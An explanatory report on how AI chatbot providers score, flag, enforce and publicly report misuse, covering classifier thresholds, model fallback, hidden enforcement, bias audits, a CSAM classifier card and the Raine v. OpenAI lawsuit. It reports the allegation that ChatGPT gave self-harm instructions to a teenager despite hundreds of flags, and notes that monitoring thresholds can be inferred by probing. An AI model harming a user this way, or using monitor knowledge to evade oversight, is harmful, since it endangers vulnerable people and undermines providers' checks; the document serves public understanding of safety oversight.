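# The gap between what an AI provider measures, reports and actually enforces

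## How AI providers monitor use, apply rules and publish figures

Companies that run AI chatbots check much of what users write and much of what the models answer. Their rules forbid uses such as fraud, malware and planning violence. The companies act when they believe someone has broken those rules, and some publish figures on how often they have acted. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe parts of this process in public policies, help pages and developer documentation.

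A provider's monitoring, enforcement and reporting produce three records, and only the provider can compare all three. The measured record is what the provider's systems log about traffic, mainly the numbers that software assigns to messages. The enforced record is what the provider did because of a rule, from refusals to bans. The reported record is what the public can read, mainly in transparency reports, which give periodic figures on bans, blocks, referrals to the police and similar actions.

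Academic research fills little of this gap. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) coded 49 sources on using language models to detect fraud and moderate content, and found that much of the literature focuses more on testing models by themselves than on how they behave inside working systems. This is partly because companies can hardly publish details of their defenses without helping the people they defend against.

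### One message, from policy to police

A network administrator might ask a chatbot for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) against an old mail server, to persuade a manager to replace it. A criminal could send an identical request.

A written rule covers the request before anyone sends it. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), people who break the rules or get around the safeguards can lose access or face "other penalties". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user, or to throttle, limit, suspend or end their access, even if it only suspects a violation. Both policies are public, and the provider has not yet recorded anything about the administrator.

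Developers also train the model itself to decline some requests. They publish test results on this behavior in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse instructions or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons while leaving out operational detail. An omitted detail is harder for a user to notice than an outright refusal. Both appear in the conversation like any other answer, so a provider that wants to count them needs a second system to recognize them.

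That second system is usually a set of classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* defines as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a restricted task or when the model produces something harmful. A classifier gives a text, image or conversation a numerical score for one category of harm. The provider sets a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms, and if the score is at or above it, the system flags the content or takes an action. A flag only records that the content reached the threshold and need not lead to any action.

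How reliable a flag is depends partly on how common real cases are in the traffic. Suppose 100 of a million messages seek help with an attack, so the base rate (the share of all messages that are real cases) is 0.01 percent. If the classifier flags 400 messages and 80 of them are real cases, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 20 percent, and its recall (the share of real cases that it flags) is 80 percent. The other 320 flags, four in five, would fall on people like the administrator.

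Classifiers also check more than the latest message. Anthropic's checks on its Claude Fable models, which are among its strongest, cover memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Words in a document can therefore trigger a block even if the user never typed them, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. Other tools look for patterns across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for account-level misuse, such as an automated influence campaign in which no single message looks harmful.

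The administrator sees none of these scores, but the provider may keep them for years. On its developer platform, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic normally removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days. But if its systems flag a chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The same periods apply to its commercial products. Anthropic can therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation, when nobody could check whether the score was right.

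Once something is flagged, the provider may take an enforcement action, which means anything it does because of a rule: refuse, block, switch model, weaken an answer, warn, ban or report. A request to build an exploit is likely to lead to fallback, which means sending a flagged request to a different and usually less capable model. In the Claude apps, Anthropic by default reruns such a request on the older Opus 4.8, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic sends Fable requests on sensitive biology to Opus 5 instead, and it blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning without sending them to another model.

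OpenAI handles a similar request differently. In its coding tool Codex, with certain GPT-5.6 models, the user sees a notice that the request "requires additional safety checks" and waits. The answer then either continues or is replaced by the message "This content can't be shown". If an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems rate as risky, OpenAI says every request from that account can temporarily go through the check, including requests on other subjects. OpenAI tells users that a notice does not by itself mean they broke the rules, and Anthropic says the same about blocks. So even if providers published the number of blocks, it would not show how many violations occurred.

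Other interventions are less visible to the user. When a classifier flags a possible attempt to make spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text placed before the user's message. This steering may only make the reply safer. If a provider deliberately makes an answer worse without refusing, this is called degradation, and the result can look to the user like an ordinary poor answer.

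People review cases after automated systems flag them. OpenAI says its trained reviewers look at a flagged conversation, the exchanges around it and the user's behavior over time, then find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. The company's public statements differ on how often staff review flagged content. In the April 2026 statement, staff assess an account or conversation when the system flags it. In OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, which is in English despite its Italian title and was updated in July 2026, staff "may review" flagged content. The weaker wording is safer to rely on because it commits the company to less. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its Azure cloud, uses a model for the first review and may bring in authorized employees when the automated result is not confident enough, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

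The administrator can lose the account because of a reviewer's finding. OpenAI states that its measures range from warnings and limits on sharing to termination, and that it "may notify" the user with details and reasons after acting, but it does not promise to. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company warns users whose prompts it believes break the policy and lets banned users appeal through a form. It can also make its detection models more sensitive for a repeat offender and relax them after a quiet period, according to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*. Anthropic may therefore treat two users who send the same prompt differently.

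Providers do not always explain a penalty when they notify the user of it. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer reported receiving a warning while building ordinary business software, then appealing without learning which prompt had caused the warning or which part of the policy applied. This is one person's account, and OpenAI's side is not public.

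In a small number of cases, providers contact people outside the company. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It may also alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its systems and reviewers detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress. A request for a mail server exploit would be unlikely to meet either condition.

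For January to June 2026, Anthropic published totals of 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals, 42,000 successful appeals and 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. These totals don't include flags, warnings, blocked requests or fallbacks. If the administrator's question went to Opus 4.8 and Anthropic took no further action, the totals would not include that enforcement action.

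### The app, the API and the scoring tool

The administrator might have used a model without opening the provider's app. Many people use models through another company's product, which sends their messages to the provider over an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The provider then deals with the product's developer, who decides what to tell the user.

Fallback from the Fable models is automatic in the apps but stays off in the API until the developer sets it up. Until then, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code with a reason for stopping, which the developer's software has to interpret. Warnings also go to the developer. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends an email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, it cuts the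 organization off. Developers can attach an ID to each of their users so that a penalty applies to one person, but OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an ID. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also makes user IDs optional and asks developers to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders themselves. This leaves some enforcement to companies that may publish nothing about it.

The checks also vary with the access route and the customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that its API safeguards differ from those in Codex. Some API customers have a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers after processing. Its staff then have no content to review, and as of August 2026 the safety systems compatible with such agreements judged each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic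 runs fewer blocking classifiers for security professionals it has vetted. That program normally requires human review of flags, but Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support such review, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Rules also differ between models from the same company. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, sensitive biology questions trigger a fallback from Opus 5.5 but not from Opus 5. A finding about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the model, the access route and the type of account.

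OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a standalone scoring tool. A developer sends it text or an image and gets back scores between 0 and 1 in 13 categories, plus a yes-or-no flag. In an example from OpenAI, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, but the score doesn't trigger any action against the film or anyone's account. Developers can also request scores alongside a generated answer. The model "still generates normally", and the developer chooses what to do. OpenAI advises against treating the scores as automatic blocking decisions and notes that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

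This free tool gives only a rough idea of how ChatGPT polices its users. ChatGPT uses "an internal version" of the tool among other systems, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, but the company does not publish that version's thresholds there. The public tool also has no separate category for cybersecurity or biology, the two subjects behind the extra checks in Codex.

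### Where the records part

The three records, and the written rules behind them, can disagree in four ways. The examples are invented.

- Scored but not acted on: a novelist's murder scene scores 0.85 for violence, the system logs the number, and the novelist gets the next chapter as usual.
- Acted on but not disclosed: a chemistry student's question goes to a weaker model, and the answer arrives without a label.
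- Promised but not enforced: a policy forbids fake product reviews, and a shop owner generates 500 of them without so much as a warning.
- Enforced but not counted in any report: a provider blocks two million prompts in six months and publishes only the number of accounts it banned.

Leaving the novelist alone is probably the right decision. The shop owner's case is more troubling, because outsiders can't tell whether the provider misses many fake reviews or has quietly chosen to tolerate them.

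Hidden enforcement is any enforcement action that the provider does not tell the affected user about. The rule behind it may be undisclosed, meaning that the provider applies it but has not published it anywhere. In the cases that providers have themselves documented, the rule is more often public and only its application is hidden. Anthropic's practice of steering a model with added instructions is an example if the user isn't notified, because the company has disclosed the practice but a given user cannot tell whether it has just happened.

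In September 2025, ChatGPT was switching some messages to another model without notifying users, The Decoder reported. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that a system being tested might move single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious coding requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 in early 2026, API request logs showed which model had answered, but only a test version of one Codex program displayed a notice, with the others due to follow within days, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. In June 2026, Anthropic apologized and began showing users a previously hidden Fable 5 safeguard, WinBuzzer (2026) reported.

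When a provider publishes a rule, outside researchers know what to look for in a behavioral audit, a test that uses only chosen inputs and observed outputs. They have no such lead for an undisclosed rule, and its existence is hard to prove even after they observe the behavior, because providers spread their rules across policies, system cards, help pages and developer documentation, and revise them often.

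## Why systems score content without acting on the score

A classifier's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold and decides what should happen above it. AI providers often leave that decision to the developers who build on their models. When providers decide for themselves, they have a good reason not to act on many high scores, because most flags for a rare harm are wrong. They may also have worse reasons, which are harder for outsiders to establish.

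### From a score to a block

OpenAI's free moderation endpoint returns a score and a separate yes-or-no flag for each of its 13 categories. In an example from *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the endpoint flags it only for violence. The threshold for violence must therefore be 0.86 or lower, and the one for graphic violence above 0.38. OpenAI publishes neither number. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) notes that "the category schema is visible, but the decision boundary is not". Outsiders can narrow the range for each threshold by sending many test inputs.

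The scores express how likely content is to belong in a category, not how bad it is. An obvious bar fight in a novel can therefore score higher than a veiled threat against a real person. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced that the scores were now calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 texts that score 0.8 belong in the category. OpenAI expected scores to stay much more consistent from one moderation model to the next, but it still warns developers that they may need to recalibrate their thresholds when it upgrades the model.

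A score of zero can mean the tool never assessed the category. Seven of the 13 categories, including harassment, hate and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a developer sends an image by itself, the tool returns 0 for all seven. Anyone who didn't know this would find a log full of zeros reassuring.

When an app shows an answer as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is finished, and the user may have read it by then. If the scoring fails, the developer gets an error instead of scores and has to decide whether to show the answer anyway.

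The endpoint itself blocks nothing, but OpenAI does use classifiers to block content in its image generator. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the system card for that product, describes one set of classifiers that stops requests before generation starts, another that stops uploaded images, and a check on the finished picture before the user sees it.

Google and Microsoft let developers choose in their settings whether to act on a score. According to Google's documentation from late 2025, developers could adjust the safety settings for its Gemini models in four categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google rated content in each category by the probability of harm, and its newer models blocked nothing in these categories by default. Developers could not turn off separate protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children.

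Microsoft's Azure filters had the opposite default at the time. They graded hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by severity in both prompts and answers, and blocked anything of medium or high severity unless the customer changed the setting. Customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or switch them to an annotate-only mode, which labels the text's severity but lets it through. A developer who moved an app from Azure to Gemini and kept Gemini's default settings would have lost the automatic block on violent text.

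### Most flags for a rare harm are wrong

Suppose a provider checks N conversations with a base rate of b. The classifier has a recall of r, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless conversations, which is its false-positive rate. That gives N × b × r correct flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

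precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Take a million conversations with 100 real cases among them, and compare two thresholds for the same classifier. The error rates are invented.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Real cases flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,999 | about 100 |
| All flags | 10,094 | about 160 |
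| Precision | 0.94% | 37.5% |
| Real cases missed | 5 | 40 |

A false-positive rate of 1 percent produces far more wrong flags than correct ones, because there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every real case. Even at the strict threshold, most flags are wrong. For half of them to be right at 60 percent recall, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than 60 of the 999,900 harmless conversations in every million, or about one in 16,700.

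A provider is most likely to score a conversation without acting on it when the score falls between the two thresholds. About 9,934 conversations fall in this range, and 35 of them are real cases. Banning every user in this group would remove about 283 innocent people for each guilty one (assuming one conversation per person), but doing nothing would leave the real cases unaddressed. The provider could also take a milder step, such as a warning or a second check by a slower, more accurate model, which does less damage when the flag is wrong.

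Looking at whole accounts helps less than one might expect. Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag if the errors are independent, but often they aren't, since a crime novelist, for example, can set off the same false alarm with every chapter.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real product because it requires the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold the provider uses. The closest public figures for the moderation endpoint are in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each category. AUPRC summarizes precision across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. OpenAI measured it on text only, using datasets available in September 2024.

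| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower category | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | stated intent | 0.826 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | with threats | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | with threats | 0.711 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 | involving violence | 0.725 |

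In every row, the classifier does worse on the narrower category, which is usually the one where a miss would matter more. Part of the difference may come from the test. A classifier that guessed at random would get an AUPRC equal to the share of real cases in the test set, so rare categories tend to score lower. Either way, a provider has less reason to act automatically on a score for threats than on a score for sexual content.

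### The possible reasons, and the evidence for each

One reason systems score content without acting on the score is that false alarms can harm users. This reason is well documented, at least in what OpenAI tells other companies. OpenAI suggests that developers use the scores for logging, audit trails, routing and human review, so it treats keeping a record as a legitimate use in itself. It does block automatically in its image generator, where a mistake does less harm. Someone whose picture is wrongly blocked can reword the request and try again, while someone who is wrongly banned may lose an account they use for work. OpenAI does not say this is why it treats the two differently, but the difference in harm is consistent with its approach.

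**Too few reviewers.** If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the loose threshold in the example creates about 840 hours of work and the strict one about 13. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to send "high-confidence or high-severity signals" to human reviewers and to limit how much harmful material those reviewers see. It also recommends Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images and videos by how urgently someone should review them. Lower-ranked items may wait a long time. This advice is for developers, so it is only an inference that the providers' own review queues work the same way.

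Some systems score content without acting on the score so that customers can decide what to do with it. This reason has the most direct evidence, since the moderation endpoint and Azure's annotate-only mode exist for this purpose. A horror-fiction site and a homework helper need different rules about violence, and one fixed threshold would suit neither. The drawback is that the provider has a record of the score, but any record of what happened next is with the customer.

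**Measurement and research.** A company can score content only to find out how much harm there is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how the social platform Pinterest does this. User reports give a poor estimate because people don't report harmful content they went looking for, and because some harms produce too few reports to count reliably. So Pinterest takes a random sample of what users see, has a language model label it, and estimates the share that breaks the rules. The labels are meant to produce that estimate, so it would be misleading to count each one that doesn't lead to a removal as an enforcement failure.

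AI providers also need scored content to build better classifiers. OpenAI trains its moderation model on data that includes de-identified real traffic. It uses active learning, in which the current model helps choose which examples experts label next, often the ones it is least sure about. A middling score is therefore useful for training, even though it would be a bad basis for a ban.

Engineers commonly run a new classifier on live traffic alongside the old one to compare them before letting the new one block anything. The evidence that AI providers do this is indirect. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated how many user-uploaded images a new classifier "would flag" compared with its existing tool. That wording suggests OpenAI scored real uploads before acting on the new scores.

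Privacy may be another reason, though this too is an inference. At the loose threshold, staff who read every flagged conversation would read 9,999 harmless ones to find 95 real cases, and many of those conversations would be about health, sex or family trouble. A company might decide not to read them to protect users' privacy. OpenAI's staff have no stored text to read when a customer has a zero-retention agreement. But privacy is a weak explanation for keeping scores longer than the text, as Anthropic does with flagged chats. It keeps the scores for up to seven years and the text for up to two.

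Providers have commercial reasons not to act on a score. Bans lose customers, warnings annoy them, and reviewing more conversations means paying more reviewers. These concerns probably sometimes influence where providers set thresholds, but no provider documents this. Outsiders can't tell whether a company doesn't act because it fears false alarms or because it fears lost revenue. Internal records could distinguish the two. If reviewers had found that most flags of a certain kind were correct and the company still did nothing about them, fear of false alarms would not explain the inaction. Lawsuits can uncover such records, which is one reason the self-harm flags in the Raine family's case against OpenAI matter.

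### OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse

The most detailed public account of such a scoring system concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM). On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model was built and tested, for a new image classifier that is free to approved organizations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST develops free safety software and was a launch partner, so it has an interest in the tool's success.

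Companies find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have verified. New images have no such fingerprint, so a classifier has to estimate whether they show abuse. NCMEC, the American reporting clearinghouse, helped OpenAI train and test its classifier on restricted data from past cases. Partners receive category scores and a flag, much as they do from the general moderation endpoint, and decide for themselves what to do with them.

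OpenAI tested the classifier offline on labeled images that it had kept out of training, and online on images that people had uploaded. Because every image in the offline test has a label, OpenAI can count the abusive images that the classifier missed. Nobody has labeled all of the uploaded images, so it is much harder to know how many abusive ones the classifier missed in the online test.

According to ROOST, OpenAI explains in the card that precision can also differ greatly between the two settings. The base rate alone can produce a large gap, so a precision figure can mislead anyone who doesn't know what share of the images were abusive. The loose threshold in the earlier example has 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. Its precision is 99 percent on a test set in which half the images are abusive, but under 1 percent on traffic in which one item in 10,000 is.

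In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first figure, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52 percent as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be correct. But the comparison doesn't show what share of flags are correct. That share could have risen from 20 to 38 percent, or from 2 to 3.8 percent. With the new classifier, reviewers would find no abuse in 62 percent of flagged images in the first case and about 96 percent in the second.

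Early partners' results are easy to misread, because each company measured something different:

- fal, which hosts image and video models, reported that reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. This is precision, and only for the highest scores.
- invideo AI, a video generation company, reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is the rate at which flags turned into one particular action.
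- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. This is recall, and only for one kind of image.

The invideo AI figure is one of the few published measures of the gap between flagging and acting. Three in four flagged cases did not end in a ban, but the figure doesn't show how many of those were false alarms and how many led to milder action.

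A developer who improves a classifier can use the gain to find more abuse or to raise fewer false alarms. The card's online comparison suggests that OpenAI used most of the gain in the version it launched to reduce false alarms. The card also covers "additional internal signals for severe subcategories". If these are, as the name implies, scores that OpenAI computes for its own use, the company can identify the worst material in a way that its partners can't.

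OpenAI announced that when someone tries to find abuse material in ChatGPT, the company will show a warning, remove the flagged conversation and pause access for 24 hours. It said repeated violations would lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. Few other categories have such a clear published link between a flag and its consequences.

Outside experts mostly praised the card. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) argues that figures like these help organizations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. Until now, these organizations have had to rely on a handful of classifiers whose makers publish almost nothing about accuracy. The praise is not fully independent, since one of the paper's five authors, Camille François, works at ROOST. The paper nonetheless states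 plainly the most troubling result, that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3 percent of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups tested.

The classifier missed about 39 percent of the abusive images tagged as Black and 10 to 16 percent of the others, so an image in the first group was two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues added that the difference holds for real traffic only if the test set resembles it, and that American racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. According to ROOST, the card also reports that the classifier did worse on the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

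It is impossible to know whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers publish no such figures. Rodriguez and colleagues partly attribute this to companies' fear of criticism and legal liability. ROOST points to the difficulty of testing on material that is illegal to possess, which discourages anyone from publishing first. These are reasons for not reporting accuracy, which is a separate matter from not acting on a score. As a result, the company that measured and published an unflattering disparity is currently the only one that people can criticize for it. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which would reduce that disadvantage.

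### Whom the scores wrongly flag

Classifiers also misjudge some people's harmless speech more often than others'. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro et al., 2024) tested five moderation systems, including OpenAI's endpoint and systems from Google and Anthropic. It used seven datasets and covered text related to nine identity groups.

The researchers measure bias using only text that should not be flagged. They divide the false-positive rate for text about one group by the rate for the whole dataset. If a system wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless text about disability and 2 percent of harmless text overall, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the system wrongly flags harmless text about that group more often than harmless text overall. For systems that return scores, the researchers compare median scores in the same way,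 which can reveal a bias even when few texts reach a threshold.

The ratio was above 1 for seven of the nine groups, with slight variation between systems. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The mistakes followed stereotypes, in that the systems tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. They also flagged television violence that would be acceptable in a PG-13 film. They made fewer such mistakes on AI-generated text than on the short user comments that earlier studies had mostly used. The study doesn't measure how much harmful text the systems missed, so a system could do well on it by flagging nothing.

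OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may have this kind of bias. To reduce it, OpenAI wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a demographic group, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which makes it harmless. After it added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version, the AUPRC for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. That is a sizable gain in overall accuracy from a low starting point, but it does not show how much of the bias remained.

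Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging. In November 2026, Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. None of the eight reliably agreed with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Being built for moderation made little difference. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

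The study's sample is small, and the community members labeled each post assuming its author belonged to the group, which a deployed filter usually can't determine. Some systems give only a general verdict on harm, so the researchers had to count every "unsafe" verdict as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. They also report written explanations from OpenAI's moderation model, although OpenAI's documentation lists only flags, scores and input types as outputs. The results for that model are therefore hard to interpret, but the main finding, that none of the eight systems handled reclaimed slurs well, doesn't depend on them.

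Both audits measure flags and labels, not what happened to users. A wrong flag may not harm a user if nobody acts on it. But the provider could act on it later, since OpenAI and Anthropic can both check an account more strictly because of its history. If scores are high for harmless writing about disability or in Black vernacular, some users will face those stricter checks sooner than others without having broken any rule.

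## When a flagged conversation leads to a ban or a police report

A provider can respond to a flag with anything from an on-screen warning to a call to the police. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a few sentences on how they choose. Much of what the public knows beyond that comes from a lawsuit, the Canadian government's demands after a mass shooting, and a handful of police records.

### The steps after a flag

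Software sorts conversations first. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), if a user seems to be planning to harm others, the company sends the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. If a user writes about self-harm, the response is mostly automatic. OpenAI trains the model to answer with sympathy and suggest a crisis line, and classifiers block answers that go against this training, with stronger protections for minors. The company mentions human reviewers only for harm to others.

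The reviewers can ban an account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may" also refer the case to the police. In August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases because it considers ChatGPT conversations uniquely private.

OpenAI does not say there what score sends a conversation to a reviewer, how quickly the reviewer should read it, or when a violation deserves a ban rather than a warning. It also does not define "imminent", although a referral can depend on that word.

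A provider can also tell someone close to the user, which is a milder step than calling the police. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, include alerts to parents. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify when the user "may need additional support". The announcement doesn't specify what would trigger a notification.

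Anthropic's wording on police reports is broader than OpenAI's August 2025 criterion. Under its privacy policy in force since September 10, 2026, Anthropic may share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to "any person" or to property (Constantin, 2026, *You are never truly anonymous*, The Next Web). The harm doesn't have to be imminent. If a user planned to burn down an empty warehouse next spring, Anthropic's wording would allow a report, but OpenAI's criterion would not cover it. "Any person" includes the user, so Anthropic's policy also appears to allow a report about someone who is suicidal. The policy permits reports but doesn't commit the company to making them.

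Anthropic explains even less about who makes the decision. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), the company's usage policy names a Safeguards Team that runs detection and monitoring, and its privacy policy mentions systems that flag conversations for safety review but no human reviewers. Brinsa found no published account of who decides to call the police, how fast they must act, or what happens to conversations that fall just short of being reported.

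Users can't learn much about this process by asking the chatbot. Brinsa describes a November 2026 paper in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno put the same five questions to two versions each of Claude, Baidu's ERNIE and Meta's Llama. One question was who sends a conversation to a human reviewer and who decides to involve the police. Both Claude models answered that they had no way to flag or report a conversation. That may be true of the models, but a user could wrongly conclude that nobody at Anthropic would report it either.

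According to ERNIE 5.0's response to the researchers, threats of violence automatically go to human moderators for real-time review. Under the English-language terms for the ERNIE Bot preview, the operator may review content but is not required to. A model's description of its provider's enforcement is therefore weak evidence of what the provider does.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after using ChatGPT regularly since the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025, the same day OpenAI published its account of human review and police referrals. The details below about what OpenAI's systems recorded are allegations from the parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), not findings by a court.

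According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image that Adam sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user between conversations, had recorded that Adam was 16. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have ended them, redirected Adam to safety resources or sent his messages to human reviewers.

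If these figures are right, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50 percent or less, so the threshold for a flag was quite low. Since most flags for a rare harm are wrong, OpenAI had a reason not to act on any single low-scoring flag. That reason is much less convincing when one account has hundreds of flags, 23 of them with very high scores, and the company's own product had recorded that the user was a minor.

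The complaint attributes the flags to OpenAI's monitoring systems, but it attributes the score for Adam's last photograph to the Moderation API, the scoring tool that OpenAI offers to developers. If the family's lawyers ran his messages through that tool after his death, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected. They wouldn't prove what its systems had recorded at the time, which OpenAI's internal logs could settle.

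The last photograph showed a noose, and the complaint alleges that the tool gave it a self-harm score of 0 percent. The lawyers also cite OpenAI documentation for the claim that the tool detects self-harm with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. Both figures can be correct because accuracy also counts harmless messages that a classifier correctly leaves alone. Where self-harm content is rare, a classifier can be highly accurate overall and still miss much of it. The case also shows a weakness of scoring each item separately, since the surrounding conversation, as quoted in the complaint, left little doubt about what the picture meant.

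OpenAI acknowledged related problems in its August 2025 statement, without discussing this case. It wrote that when its systems fail to block content they should have blocked, the classifier has usually underestimated its severity. It also wrote that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A model might first suggest a crisis line and, many messages later, give an answer it should have refused.

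The parents contrast all this with how OpenAI handles copyright. ChatGPT refuses when someone asks for the full text of a recent book. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's rules for the model required it to categorically refuse requests for copyrighted material, but only to "take extra care" when the topic was suicide.

This contrast is good evidence that OpenAI can make a model follow a firm rule, but weaker evidence that it should have cut off Adam's conversations. When ChatGPT refuses a request for a whole book, the user can keep typing. Such requests are also easy to recognize, and a mistaken refusal does little harm, whereas ending a conversation with a suicidal person could leave them with nobody to talk to. The comparison is most persuasive for requests about suicide methods, which the model can refuse while continuing to talk. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early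 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, but the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave them to Adam.

In a court filing on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts he had had years before he first used it. They also argued that he had misused the product, since the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

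In its public reply, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The reply didn't address the number of flags. OpenAI's main figure, that ChatGPT suggested help 100 times, doesn't contradict the family's figure of 377 messages flagged by the moderation system. Neither figure shows whether anyone at OpenAI read the conversations while Adam was alive.

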